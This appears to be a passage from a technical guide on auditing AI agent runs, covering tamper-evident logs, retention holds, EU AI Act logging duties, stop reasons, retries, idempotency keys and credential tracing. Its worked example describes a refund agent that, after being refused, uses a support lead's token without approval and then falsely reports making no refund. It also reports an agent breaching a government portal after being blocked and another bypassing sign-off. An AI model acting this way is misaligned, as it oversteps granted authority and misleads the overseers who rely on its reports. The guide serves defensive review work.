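Suppose somebody changes the amount in entry 2 to €48, to make it look as if the agent requested the right refund. A checker who repeats the calculation gets 273, but the stored hash is 309. If the editor replaces 309 with 273, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the calculation now gives 995 instead of 247. To remove every mismatch, the editor has to recompute all the later hashes too, which changes the last one from 425 to 989. Anyone who kept the original last hash can then tell that the log has changed.

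Deleting an entry has a similar effect. Without entry 3, entry 4 follows entry 2, and the calculation gives 247 where the log has 813.

The toy function is easy to defeat, because €84 and €1,084 produce the same hash. Sharif's format uses SHA-256, a standard function, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same SHA-256 hash. The hash covers the whole record, including the time and the tool's name, and is stored in the next entry. The harness must also put the fields in a fixed layout before it computes the hash, since the same content in a different order would give a different result.

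### What a valid chain leaves open

If somebody removes entries 4 to 6, the three that remain still pass every check. A reviewer would conclude that the agent twice asked for too much money and then stopped, with no sign that it had used the support lead's token. To detect the removal, the reviewer needs a record of the last hash, or at least of the number of entries, kept where the person who edited the log could not change it.

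In Sharif's format, every run should end with a closing entry, and monitoring software should flag a run without one as "orphaned". But a person who can write to the log can add a false closing entry, so Sharif also recommends storing a summary hash of the run in a separate system. That hash covers every entry except the closing one, which records what ended the run. An owner who adopts the format should therefore also store a hash of the closing entry in a separate system.

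Each run also starts a new chain, so someone could delete all of run R-204 without breaking a link. A numbered list of runs and their last hashes, kept outside the log, would show that the run is missing.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that the harness never recorded. If the harness fails to log step 4, it computes the hash for step 5 from step 3, and the chain is still valid. A reviewer can find the omission only by comparing the log with another record, such as the payment service's. A valid chain can also contain false entries. The agent's closing statement that it made no refund would pass the check whether or not the payment service had paid one.

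Digital signatures add evidence of who produced a record. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a valid signature doesn't guarantee true contents, and that nobody can detect changes made before signing. Anyone who obtains the signing key can forge new records, so the owner must keep the key out of the tools' reach as well.

Lawful deletion creates a different weakness. When a customer has a right to erasure under EU data protection law, Sharif's format replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash, so a checker can accept the break. Because the next entry also contains that hash, anyone able to edit the log could remove an inconvenient record, copy its hash and write a plausible tombstone. Reviewers should match every tombstone to an erasure request.

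A crash or storage fault can also break the chain, so a break doesn't prove tampering. Sharif's draft lists both among the causes, yet its checking rules require software to flag any mismatch as tampering. The reviewer should keep the damaged chain together with any recovered data and look for the cause.

### Proposed formats and their standing

The formats from Sharif and from Birkholz and colleagues are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents, not standards. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. A draft lapses after at most six months unless its authors renew it.

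The IETF's document tracker listed the first version of Sharif's draft as an individual submission, with no IETF group responsible for it. The draft's "Standards Track" label reflects only the author's intention. Sharif published a second version on August 19, 2026, and it expires on February 19, 2027.

Birkholz and colleagues issued a new version on August 31 under a slightly longer title, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (2026). They had presented the idea at the IETF's 125th meeting, to the group that decides where new proposals should go, and noted that no IETF standard for such records existed. At the 126th meeting, a further proposal would have put these records inside vCon, a format for storing conversations. The proposal shows interest in the records but doesn't mean the IETF has adopted them.

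Sharif's format forbids raw inputs, outputs and tool arguments in the log and stores their hashes instead. A reviewer of the refund run would therefore have to look up the €84 in a separate content store. Birkholz and colleagues put messages, tool arguments and results in the record itself and sign it when the conversation ends or at set checkpoints. Their record is easier to read, but if a run crashes before the first signature, nothing protects what the harness has written so far. A third draft, *AGTP-LOG* (2026), has the log's operator sign each entry, so the agent never holds the signing key.

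An owner can add a hash chain now, because it needs only a standard hash function. Sharif estimates that hashing and signing together take about two milliseconds per entry, far less than a model takes to respond.

### How long the records last

Some of the records a reviewer needs belong to other companies, which delete them on their own schedule. According to Darinor, OpenAI keeps API data for 30 days by default, and keeps none for customers with a zero-retention agreement. Thirty days may be too short. After the intrusion into the Australian government portal, the agency received notice after twelve weeks, when a copy kept for 30 days would already have been deleted for almost eight weeks.

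In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes investigations into employees' unapproved use of AI tools. She says firewall records of connections to AI platforms are likely to disappear first and are frequently gone before her team starts work. When her team asked for logs, some organisations replied three days later that they couldn't find them or didn't store them. Others had wrongly believed they were logging events.

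Wityak gives no counts, and her cases come from organisations that had not planned for a review of these tools. An owner who has deliberately built an agent should be better prepared. But the same firewall records would show whether an agent's traffic had gone around the gateway, so the owner should find out how long they are kept before anything fails. The quickest test is to request last month's records and see how much is still available.

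Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping agent records for at least twelve months. They report that the payment card industry's security standard requires logs to be kept for twelve months, with three months available immediately. The rules for US federal cloud services, they report, require twelve months in active storage and eighteen more in cold storage, which costs less but is slower to search.

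Keeping entries that contain hashes in place of content takes little storage. Sharif estimates 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year for an agent that produces 10,000 entries a day. An owner may want to delete the full inputs and outputs sooner than the entries. The hashes can then confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but they can't restore deleted text, so the owner still has to keep the content for longer than complaints usually take to arrive.

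### Placing a hold on a run

A hold suspends deletion of one run's records. The owner should place it as soon as somebody reports a problem, before anyone has confirmed the report, because the owner can lift a hold later but can't recover a deleted record.

1. List every place that may have a record of the run: the harness's log, the content store, the gateway, the firewall, the order system and the payment service. Include the access records for the support lead's token.
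2. Suspend automatic deletion in each store. Some storage services have a "legal hold" setting that blocks deletion until somebody removes it. Where a store can't hold a single run, copy the records out and note who made the copy, when, and its hash.
3. Write to outside companies the same day, with the identifiers and times of the requests, and ask them to preserve their records.
4. Save whatever may change before the review, such as prompt version 12, the refund tool's code and the permissions of both tokens.
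5. Leave the agent's machine running, but cut it off from the network if the agent may still be acting. Wityak notes that evidence in a device's memory is at risk from every further action on that device.
6. Name the person who can lift the hold, and set a date to reconsider it, because the records contain a customer's data.

The hold should cover more time than the run. Run R-204 stopped at 10:04:00, but a payment request that timed out may still have gone through later. The owner needs the payment service's records up to when it had completed or dropped all six requests.

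### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets logging requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products and systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and access to essential services. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk. The refund agent probably isn't, in which case these requirements don't apply to it.

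| Article | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer | Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months |

The provider is the party that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can be both. Logs must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law sets a different period. Articles 19 and 26(6) apply to each party only for the logs it controls. If a supplier hosts the agent and keeps its logs, the deployer should secure access to them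 in the contract.

Article 12 requires less than a reviewer needs. The recorded events must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the article lists the log's contents in detail only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention credentials, request counts or protection against alteration. A log could comply without showing the owner which token an agent had used.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, says the Omnibus also clarified the grace period in Article 111(2) for systems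 already on the market. The owner of an older system would need to check that article to know whether either date applies.

Sharif's draft is unreliable on these points. The August version, which came out more than three weeks after the Omnibus took effect, still gives August 2026 as the starting date and attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12. An owner can use the draft's chain without relying on its compliance tables.

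### Logging standards in preparation

ISO lists ISO/IEC 24970 under the title *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, though Sharif describes it as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems. It covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, and is meant for use with a risk management system.

In June 2026, ISO listed the standard as "under publication", with final production to take up to seven weeks. In early September, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft, though that listing may have been out of date. An owner should check ISO's catalogue before a contract or policy describes the standard as published.

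A European standard, prEN 18229-1, is further behind. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) connects both documents with Article 12. According to VDE, a German technical association, the European draft refers to the ISO/IEC text and covers how to choose the events to log, what deployers need for monitoring and what the instructions for use should contain. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* shows that on May 28, 2026, the draft entered its enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on it. Publication is planned for May 30, 2027, which would give providers about six months to apply the standard before the first of the postponed duties begins.

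## Establishing why the run stopped and how many attempts it made

The log of run R-204 gives "time limit" as the stop reason. This is correct, but an owner who read no further might just give the agent more time. The agent had waited 180 of the run's 240 seconds for a payment service that didn't answer two refund calls, and one of the refunds had gone through anyway. The reviewer therefore also has to find out what led to the stop and how many attempts the agent had made.

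### Finding the stop reason

The harness's log entries are better evidence of why a run stopped than the model's last message, because the model may have had no information about a limit, a cancellation or a crash. A reviewer can check the possible reasons in this order and stop at the first that fits.

1. Look for an end entry. If there is none, the run is still going, is waiting for approval or has crashed. The last entry usually settles which: recent activity, an open approval request, or a tool call that started and never finished.
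2. Look for a cancellation and the person or program that sent it.
3. Compare the run's steps, time and cost with the limits in force that day. A run that reached a limit may still end with a polite closing message, as R-204 did.
4. Look for an error that halted the run. It may come from a tool, the model's provider or a content filter (software that checks text and blocks some of it).
5. If nothing has fitted so far, the model ended its own turn. Read its last message beside the last tool results to see whether it finished the task, declined it, gave up after a refused request or broke off in mid-sentence.

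Some toolkits use "refusal" when a model declines a task. A service refusing a request is a different event, so the two have separate rows here.

| Stop reason | What the log shows | What a reviewer may take it for |
|---|---|---|
| Model ended its turn | A final message and no tool call | A finished task |
| Model declined the task | A final message in ordinary text, sometimes with a special code | Success |
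| Step, time or cost limit | A total that matches the limit | A slow model, when the cause was a loop, a blocked tool or repeated timeouts |
| Tool error | An error on the last tool call and no later step | An action that had no effect |
| Refused request | A refusal as a tool result, then a message in which the agent gives up | Success, or a service that was down |
| Content filter | A filter event and no delivered answer | A run that did nothing |
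| Approval never given | An open approval request, or an automatic denial | A run in progress, or a person's decision |
| Human cancellation | A cancel request, ideally with its sender | A crash or a provider's error |
| Crash | No end entry, or one with empty fields | A cancellation, or a run that changed nothing |

The effect of a content filter is easy to misjudge because the filter can act at the start or end of a run. A filter on the input may stop the run before the agent calls any tools. A filter on the final answer acts after the tools have finished, so the user may receive nothing even though the agent has already sent an email or made a payment.

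### Codes in two agent toolkits

A toolkit supplies a ready-made harness, and the stop reasons in the owner's log are often the toolkit's own codes. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists five result codes for the company's Agent SDK. OpenAI's *Running agents* instead describes exceptions, signals that interrupt a program when it can't continue normally.

| Event | Anthropic's toolkit | OpenAI's toolkit |
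|---|---|---|
| Model gives a final answer | "success" | Final output, no exception |
| Run reaches the step limit | "error_max_turns" | "MaxTurnsExceeded" |
| Run reaches the cost limit | "error_max_budget_usd" | None listed |
| Model's output has the wrong form | "error_max_structured_output_retries" | "ModelBehaviorError" |
| Tool takes too long | None listed | "ToolTimeoutError", if the developer chose that setting |
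| Developer's filter blocks the text | None listed | "InputGuardrailTripwireTriggered" or "OutputGuardrailTripwireTriggered" |
| Provider fails or somebody cancels | "error_during_execution" | None listed |

Anthropic's toolkit also has a "stop_reason" field, but like OpenTelemetry's finish reasons, it shows why the model stopped producing text in its last response, not why the run stopped. Anthropic's *Stop reasons* confirms that when a run reaches the step or cost limit, the field still holds the value from the last response before the limit. A reviewer should read the result code first and use this field only for detail.

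The "stop_reason" field matters when a model declines a task. Anthropic lists no error code for this and tells developers to check the field for "refusal", so a dashboard that tracks only result codes could count declined tasks as successes. Even that check may miss a model that declines in ordinary words and ends its turn normally, so somebody has to read the message.

A run can also end with an empty message. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* describes empty replies with the value "end_turn", which normally marks a finished response, so a program that checks only this value would treat the run as complete. The guide advises against resending the same conversation and suggests adding a new message that asks the model to continue.

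A reviewer can't tell from "error_during_execution" alone why a run stopped, because it covers a failed request to the model's provider, a cancelled request and a crash. After a crash, the cost fields may be zero and "stop_reason" is empty, but "stop_reason" is also empty if an error occurs before the model's first response. To tell a cancellation from a crash, the owner should have the harness write its own entry when somebody presses the cancel button.

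Approvals can mislead in a similar way. In the default mode of Anthropic's toolkit, a tool call outside the allowed list goes to the developer's code, which asks for approval. Without that code, the toolkit denies the call, and the log contains a denial that no person made. OpenAI's toolkit lets developers change the message the model receives after a rejection, and the example message in the documentation attributes the rejection to a human reviewer. A person reviewing the run should therefore look for the approver's identity in the harness's entry rather than rely on that message.

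OpenAI's newer *Running agents* guide also covers runs that pause for approval. A paused run hasn't ended, so an owner who searches only for errors will miss it. A daily list of approval requests older than a few hours would include it.

Developers can also accidentally hide the fact that a run hit a limit. In OpenAI's toolkit, an error handler can replace "MaxTurnsExceeded" with an ordinary final output, such as an apology for not finishing, and can leave that output out of the conversation history. This is better for the user than an error, but the log then needs a separate entry for the limit. The closing message in R-204 could hide a limit in the same way. Anthropic's toolkit would probably have ended that run with "success", because the model replied without calling a tool.

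When no handler is in place, a reviewer could make the opposite mistake and take an exception with no output as evidence that the agent changed nothing. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the run ended with no final answer and no retrievable tool result, although some of the work appeared to be complete.

A single failed run can also produce two error records. The documentation for Qoder, another agent toolkit, warns that an unsuccessful result and a later process exception can describe the same failed session. Anthropic's toolkit also returns an error result and then raises an exception when a run started with a single query fails. Counting both would double the failure rate, so owners should count failures by run identifier. When a run reaches the step limit, Qoder's documentation advises looking for loops or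 blocked tools before raising the limit.

### Run statuses in finished products

People who buy an agent as part of a product may see only a status for each run. LiveAgent, a customer-service product, uses four statuses: Submitted, Waiting, Completed and Failed. "Waiting" means the model's provider is temporarily limiting requests. "Completed" normally means the agent resolved or transferred the customer's ticket, or submitted a summary of it.

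LiveAgent closes any run that stays in Submitted for more than ten minutes. It marks the run as failed, with the reason "Execution timed out", if the agent made no tool calls, and as completed if the agent made at least one. A run in which the agent read a ticket and then hung would therefore be marked as completed. An owner can look for such runs by listing completed runs that lasted about ten minutes and have no resolution, transfer or summary.

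PlanRadar, which sells software for construction projects, uses the run statuses Completed, Failed, Running and Deleted. "Completed" includes runs in which the agent decided that nothing was needed. "Failed" includes runs that reached a limit and runs that the security policy stopped, so a reviewer can't tell from the status alone whether the agent had a technical problem or attempted something forbidden. "Deleted" means that somebody deleted the agent, and doesn't show why the run stopped.

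PlanRadar's execution log marks the blocked step, but only the agent's creator and the account owner can open the log. The line about the block appears in the creator's language, so a reviewer who searches for the English word "blocked" could miss it.

Monitoring software can also hide refusals. Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents for the Agent Timeline*, a vendor's guide, describes a filter that shows only failures. The filter relies on the tool's code to mark a call as an error, and the guide's example code does so only after an exception. If the refund tool returned "Refused: above the token's €50 limit" as ordinary text, steps 2 and 3 of R-204 would be missing from the filtered view. The tool should set an error type for every refusal, even when the model receives the explanation as text.

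### Where retries happen

Four layers of software can repeat a failed action, each without any sign of what the others are doing.

- The client library resends a request that timed out.
- The harness runs the whole tool call again.
- The model reads the error and makes a new tool call.
- A job system starts the entire run again.

Retry limits at different layers multiply. Suppose the library sends each request up to 3 times, the harness runs each tool call up to 4 times and the model makes the call 5 times. The service may then receive 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 requests, while the model's output contains only 5 calls. If a job system also runs everything twice, the maximum is 120. If 60 requests were sent one after another and each reached a 30-second timeout, they would take half an hour.

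Settings often cause confusion because some count attempts, which include the first try, and others count retries, which don't. If the three settings above counted retries, the maximum would be 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 requests before the job system repeated anything.

The product is only an upper limit, because software doesn't repeat every kind of failure. In R-204, the library allowed three attempts per call, the harness added none and the model made four refund calls, so the maximum was 12 requests. The actual number was 8, because the two refused calls caused one request each. A reviewer has to add up the requests recorded for each call instead of multiplying the settings.

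Definable's *Error handling* describes a toolkit that can retry at two levels. Model retries repeat a single request to the provider, while agent retries repeat the entire run after a connection failure or timeout. Repeating a run is riskier when the agent can make changes, because the first run may already have made some of them. The model may also choose different steps the second time, so the logs of the two runs may not match line by line.

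Some job systems manage an agent from outside the toolkit. Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* runs the agent's loop inside a Temporal workflow and each model call as a separate activity. OpenAI recommends this kind of integration for runs that may involve long waits, retries or restarts. The owner then needs both the job system's records and the harness's to know whether a run started over.

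The conversation history is an unreliable record of how many attempts a run made. When a conversation is locked, OpenAI's toolkit retries automatically. If the application stores the history itself, the toolkit also tries to remove recently saved entries so that the retry doesn't create duplicates. A reviewer who then counted attempts from the history would miss the first one.

Attempts at the same job may also be spread across several run records. In LiveAgent, the next event that matches the agent's rule automatically creates a new run, so three failed runs on one ticket may be three attempts at the same job. The reviewer should therefore search by ticket as well as by run.

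### Counting every attempt

To count attempts exactly, a reviewer needs a run number, a step number and an attempt number for each request. The code that sends the request has to assign the attempt number. Repeated runs of the same job should share a job number. If one step can contain several tool calls, each call also needs its own identifier. Anthropic's toolkit, for instance, can run several read-only calls from one step at the same time.

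A fingerprint shows which requests were the same. It is a hash of the tool's name and arguments, with the fields in a fixed order. The hash should leave out values that change with every attempt, such as the time and the request's identifier, or no two fingerprints will match. The credential should be recorded in its own field, so that a reviewer can see when an agent repeated a request under a different authority.

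In R-204, the number before the point is the step, and the number after it is the attempt. The last column comes from the payment service's own record.

| Attempt | Sent | Fingerprint | Harness's log | Payment service's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10:00:04 | 7b20 | Order returned | Not involved |
| 2.1 | 10:00:12 | c41e | Refused | Refused |
| 3.1 | 10:00:21 | c41e | Refused | Refused |
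| 4.1 | 10:00:40 | c41e | Timed out | Dropped unprocessed |
| 4.2 | 10:01:10 | c41e | Timed out | Paid €84 at 10:01:52 |
| 4.3 | 10:01:40 | c41e | Timed out | Dropped unprocessed |
| 5.1 | 10:02:28 | c41e | Timed out | Dropped unprocessed |
| 5.2 | 10:02:58 | c41e | Timed out | Dropped unprocessed |
| 5.3 | 10:03:28 | c41e | Timed out | Dropped unprocessed |

The agent made four refund calls, which caused eight refund requests and one payment. The review should report all three numbers.

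The customer received €84 for a lamp that cost €48, which is €36 too much. The overpayment could grow if an employee believed the agent's closing report, "I made no refund", and refunded the €48 by hand. The customer would then have €132. Nobody should repeat or replace a payment with an unknown outcome until the payment service's record shows whether it went through.

### Timeouts and idempotency keys

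A timeout means only that no answer arrived before the client stopped waiting. The request may have been lost on the way, or the service may have carried it out and the answer may have been lost. The service may also still have been working on the request, as in attempt 4.2, where the payment went through 12 seconds after the library timed out. The harness's log looks the same in all these cases.

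Repeating a read rarely matters, since reading an order twice leaves it unchanged. Repeating a write can make a second payment or send a second email. Checking the service's record too early can also mislead the reviewer. At 10:01:45, the payment service would have shown no refund, although one went through seven seconds later. The reviewer should check again after the longest time the service can take to process a request.

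An idempotency key is a unique identifier that a client attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. The service carries out the action once and stores the result with the key. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without acting again. The service has to support this, and the owner needs to know how long it stores keys, because once the service deletes a key, it will treat a retry with that key as a new request.

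The protection a key gives depends on which layer creates it. A new key for every request gives no protection. A new key for every tool call protects against duplicates from the library's retries, but steps 4 and 5 of R-204 would have had different keys and could have caused two payments. The harness should create one key for each intended action, here the refund for the lamp in order 5519, and reuse it if the model calls the tool again or the job system restarts the run.

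The refund tool in R-204 sent no idempotency key. If the payment service had processed all six requests that timed out, the customer could have received €504, unless the service capped refunds at the value of the order. A key would have limited the refund to one payment, but the amount would still have been wrong because the first request was for €84.

If an agent corrects a request but reuses its key, such as by sending €48 with the key it had used for €84, the service may reject the mismatch or return the old result. So the tool should look up the first request before it sends a corrected one. The refund agent had no tool for looking up a refund, so after a timeout it could do little except repeat the call or give up.

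The log should contain both the key and the fingerprint. Two requests with the same fingerprint and different keys may be an accidental repeat or separate refunds for two identical lamps. The key shows whether the harness treated them as one action.

### What the agent did after a refusal

A count of attempts doesn't show whether the agent was right to keep trying. After a request fails, an agent may repeat it, correct it or look for another way to get the same result.

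A repeat is a request with the same fingerprint and credential as an earlier one. It makes sense after a timeout if the request is a read or has an idempotency key. After a refusal, it normally achieves nothing. Step 3 of R-204 repeated step 2 exactly and received the same answer.

A correction changes the request to fit the rule. In R-204, requesting €48, the lamp's price, would have been the right refund and within the token's €50 limit. The log would then show the same tool and credential with a new fingerprint.

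An agent seeks another route when it tries to get a refused result through a different tool, account or address. In step 4, the agent sent the same €84 request with the support lead's token. The fingerprint didn't change, so a reviewer who compared only the arguments would mistake this for another repeat.

A fingerprint can't always distinguish a correction from another route. Suppose the agent had split the €84 into refunds of €50 and €34. Each request would use the agent's own token and new arguments and pass the €50 limit, so it would look like a correction. But together the two payments would do what the limit was meant to prevent. The reviewer has to find out what the limit was for, possibly from the person who set it.

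A blocked agent is sometimes right to try another route. For example, if a website blocks it, it may find the same public figures in an official report. According to Anthropic, when the toolkit denies a tool call, the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. An owner should therefore expect agents to try alternatives after a refusal, and decide in advance which ones are acceptable. The article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that an agent shouldn't respond to a blocked request by searching for another route unless that change is visible and governed.

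Owners can search for cases where an agent was refused and then succeeded another way, even in runs that ended normally. For each refused request, the search lists later successful requests in the same run that concern the same order, file or dataset but use a different tool, credential or address. A person then reads the matches, some of which will be harmless alternatives. The search covers runs that a list of errors would omit because the agent eventually succeeded.

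### The Medicare portal case

The OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government portal in June 2026, mentioned earlier, began with a research question about public spending on medicines. OpenAI was testing an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

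Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had met blocks and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | The agent accesses the portal |
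| August 11 or 12 | OpenAI finds the access in a review of past runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| September 11 | The agency's security team reads the email |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

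OpenAI found the access because it had kept records of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it searched after the Hugging Face intrusion in July. The exact day of the discovery is slightly uncertain. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) gives August 11, while the tabled documents show that OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by August 12. The evidence had been in OpenAI's records for almost eight weeks before anybody noticed it.

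OpenAI then took about another month to tell the agency. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts the full 84-day delay from the first access. OpenAI sent the message to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read it almost 36 hours after it arrived, which added little to the 84 days.

The first account was also incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister on September 18 repeated this. Ten days later, OpenAI listed credentials among what the model had retrieved, in a public statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It still reported no access to individual patient records. Services Australia had meanwhile been checking its own logs to see whether the agent had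 done more than OpenAI described. An affected service should always do this, because the operator's first report may be based on an incomplete review of the run.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that monitoring now runs during its agents' tests and raises an alarm when a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. According to Infobae, he credited this change with helping OpenAI give much faster notice in another case, when it told the state government of New South Wales about an improper access within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company is also searching its agents' tests back to November 2025.

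Australia may soon require faster notice. By November, the government had accepted the recommendations of an urgent review, including mandatory reports when a model acts out of control. Infobae notes that the announcement gave no deadlines or penalties and didn't define what counts as out of control.

Kwon told the inquiry it was "better to inform, even with partial information". An owner whose agent has reached another organisation's system should therefore write to a named security contact as soon as the log shows the access. The message should give the times, the request identifiers and the addresses the agent used, so that the other organisation can search its own records before they expire. It should also separate what the owner has confirmed from what they have yet to check.

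## Establishing which tool and credential each action used

The payment service refunded €84 on the support lead's token, so in its record the refund looks like the support lead's work. The tool name doesn't show which token was used, because the agent called the same refund tool with both. A reviewer has to trace the payment to the run, the agent and the credential, and then find the person whose authority the credential carried.

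### Tracing a payment back to a person

The service's record is the place to start because it shows what actually changed. For this refund, the payment service has the following entry.

| Field | Payment service's entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund of €84, order 5519 |
| Received | 10:01:10 |
| Processed | 10:01:52 |
| Credential | Token L |
| Request identifier | q-7731 |

The harness created the request identifier and sent it with the request, so the reviewer can work backwards from it.

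1. Search the harness's log for q-7731. It belongs to attempt 4.2 of run R-204.
2. Read the fields for the whole run, which give the agent, its version and its owner, the manager of customer service.
3. Look up token L in the shop's list of credentials. The shop issued it to the support lead.
4. Compare the amount with each token's limit. Token A allowed refunds of up to €50, so the agent could not have made this one with its own token.
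5. Look for the support lead's approval. There is none on record.

The agent sent the request using the support lead's authority, and the manager is responsible for the agent. A report that the refund "came from the support lead's account" would be accurate, but most readers would wrongly blame the support lead.

If the payment service had kept only the time of payment, 10:01:52, and not the identifier, the reviewer could easily have chosen the wrong request. The last request before that time was attempt 4.3, sent at 10:01:40, but the service paid attempt 4.2. Both attempts have the same amount, tool and token, so the reviewer could not have found the mistake from anything else in the harness's log.

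The reviewer should also list every refund that the payment service made on token L and match each one to a run, because R-204 may not have been the first run to use the token. A refund without a matching run may be the support lead's own work, or it may come from a program whose log nobody has checked.

The log shows that the agent used token L, but not how the agent got access to it. The refund tool may have held both tokens and let the model choose one by name. A developer may have programmed the harness to try a second token after a refusal. Or the token may have appeared in something the agent read. In that case, the input to an earlier step will contain the token or the label that a filter replaced it with.

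The Internet-Draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the language model should never have access to credentials. That would keep the token out of the model's input, but it wouldn't have prevented step 4 if the refund tool let the model choose a token by name, because a model can misuse a credential without reading it.

### What a tool's name leaves out

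Suppose the harness had logged only the tool's name and the outcome of each call.

| Step | Log with the tool only | Log with the credential |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | refund: refused | refund, €84, token A: refused |
| 3 | refund: refused | refund, €84, token A: refused |
| 4 | refund: timed out | refund, €84, token L, no approval: timed out |
| 5 | refund: timed out | refund, €84, token L, no approval: timed out |

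A reviewer with the shorter log would see that a tool failed four times and might blame the whole run on an unreliable payment service. Once someone discovered the €84 payment, the obvious explanation would be that the service had ignored the agent's €50 limit. The shop might then ask the payment company to fix a limit that had worked correctly, and leave token L where the agent could use it again.

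In the longer log, the credential field shows that the agent switched tokens at step 4. The permissions recorded for the run show that this raised the agent's limit from €50 to €500, and the approval field shows that nobody had approved the switch.

Request fingerprints would add a small clue to the shorter log by showing that the service refused the same request twice and then stopped refusing it. But that change doesn't prove that the agent had found a stronger credential, because a request that times out may never have reached the access check.

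### What each kind of credential can prove

An owner can give an agent its own identity, a user's token, or a service account that several programs share. This choice determines what a reviewer can later prove from the service's record.

| Credential | What the service's record can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own identity | This agent's credential accompanied the request | On whose behalf the agent acted |
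| A borrowed user token | The request carried this user's authority | Whether the user or an agent sent it |
| A shared service account | Some program with access to the account sent the request | Which program, for whom, and in which run |

A shared account gives the weakest evidence of which agent acted. If the shop ran five agents on one account and three of them were handling refunds at 10:01, the payment service's record would fit all three. The harness's log could still identify the run, but the reviewer would depend on a record that the agent's operator controls. Kasselman and colleagues advise against using static API keys (long-lived passwords for programs) as an agent's identity, partly because such keys don't identify who is using them.

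Their draft would instead give every agent exactly one identifier, which stays the same for the lifetime of the identity. If anyone reuses an identifier after an agent is gone, old log entries will seem to describe its successor. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft for platforms that host many agents per customer, proposes identifiers that the platform can never reassign.

When an agent uses a person's token, its actions can be indistinguishable from that person's in the log. In the Kiro outage, an agent with an engineer's access bypassed a two-person sign-off. An access log that named only the engineer would look the same if the engineer had made the change by hand, so a reviewer would need the agent's identifier on the request. They would also need a record of the access decision to find out whether the sign-off rule exempted the engineer's role or didn't cover the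 route the agent took.

Even when an agent has its own identity, a record under that identity is weaker evidence that the agent acted if somebody can copy the credential. A service accepts a bearer token from anyone who presents it, so the record shows only that the sender had the token. Token L worked for the agent, so either it was a bearer token or the agent also had the key it required.

A key-bound credential gives stronger evidence. The agent signs each request with a private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key tied to the agent's identity. A thief who copied only the credential could not produce the signature.

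If an agent connects to a service through a gateway, the service may record the gateway as the sender instead of the agent. This can happen when the agent proves its identity while opening a secure connection, and the gateway ends that connection and opens another to the service. Kasselman and colleagues recommend signing the request itself in such cases, because that signature can pass through the gateway intact. An owner who installs a gateway to count requests should check afterwards which sender the services record.

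### How a delegated token names both parties

A delegated token can name both the user and the agent, unlike the agent's own identity, which omits the user, or a borrowed token, which omits the agent. RFC 8693, which the IETF published in 2020, defines how a program can exchange one token for another. It is a finished standard, unlike the drafts in this section, and it extends OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for giving a program limited access to an account without the user's password.

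The agent sends two tokens to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The support lead's token shows whose authority the agent wants to use, and the agent's own token identifies it as the requester. If its rules allow the delegation, the server issues a new token and signs it so that the payment service can check that nobody has altered it.

Suppose the support lead had agreed to let the agent make a refund for order 5519. The new token might contain these fields, which the standard calls claims:

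| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub | support-lead | The subject, whose authority the token carries |
| act | refund-agent | The actor, who is using that authority |
| aud | payment-service | The service that should accept the token |
| scope | refund | What the actor may do |
| exp | 10:05:00 | When the token expires |
| jti | t-881 | The token's own identifier |

If the payment service recorded these claims with the refund, a reviewer could see that the agent had acted on the support lead's authority, but not whether the support lead wanted this refund. The scope permits refunds without setting an amount, so it would allow an €84 refund as well as the correct €48 one. Unless the token also includes a limit, the reviewer has to look for one in the payment service's rules.

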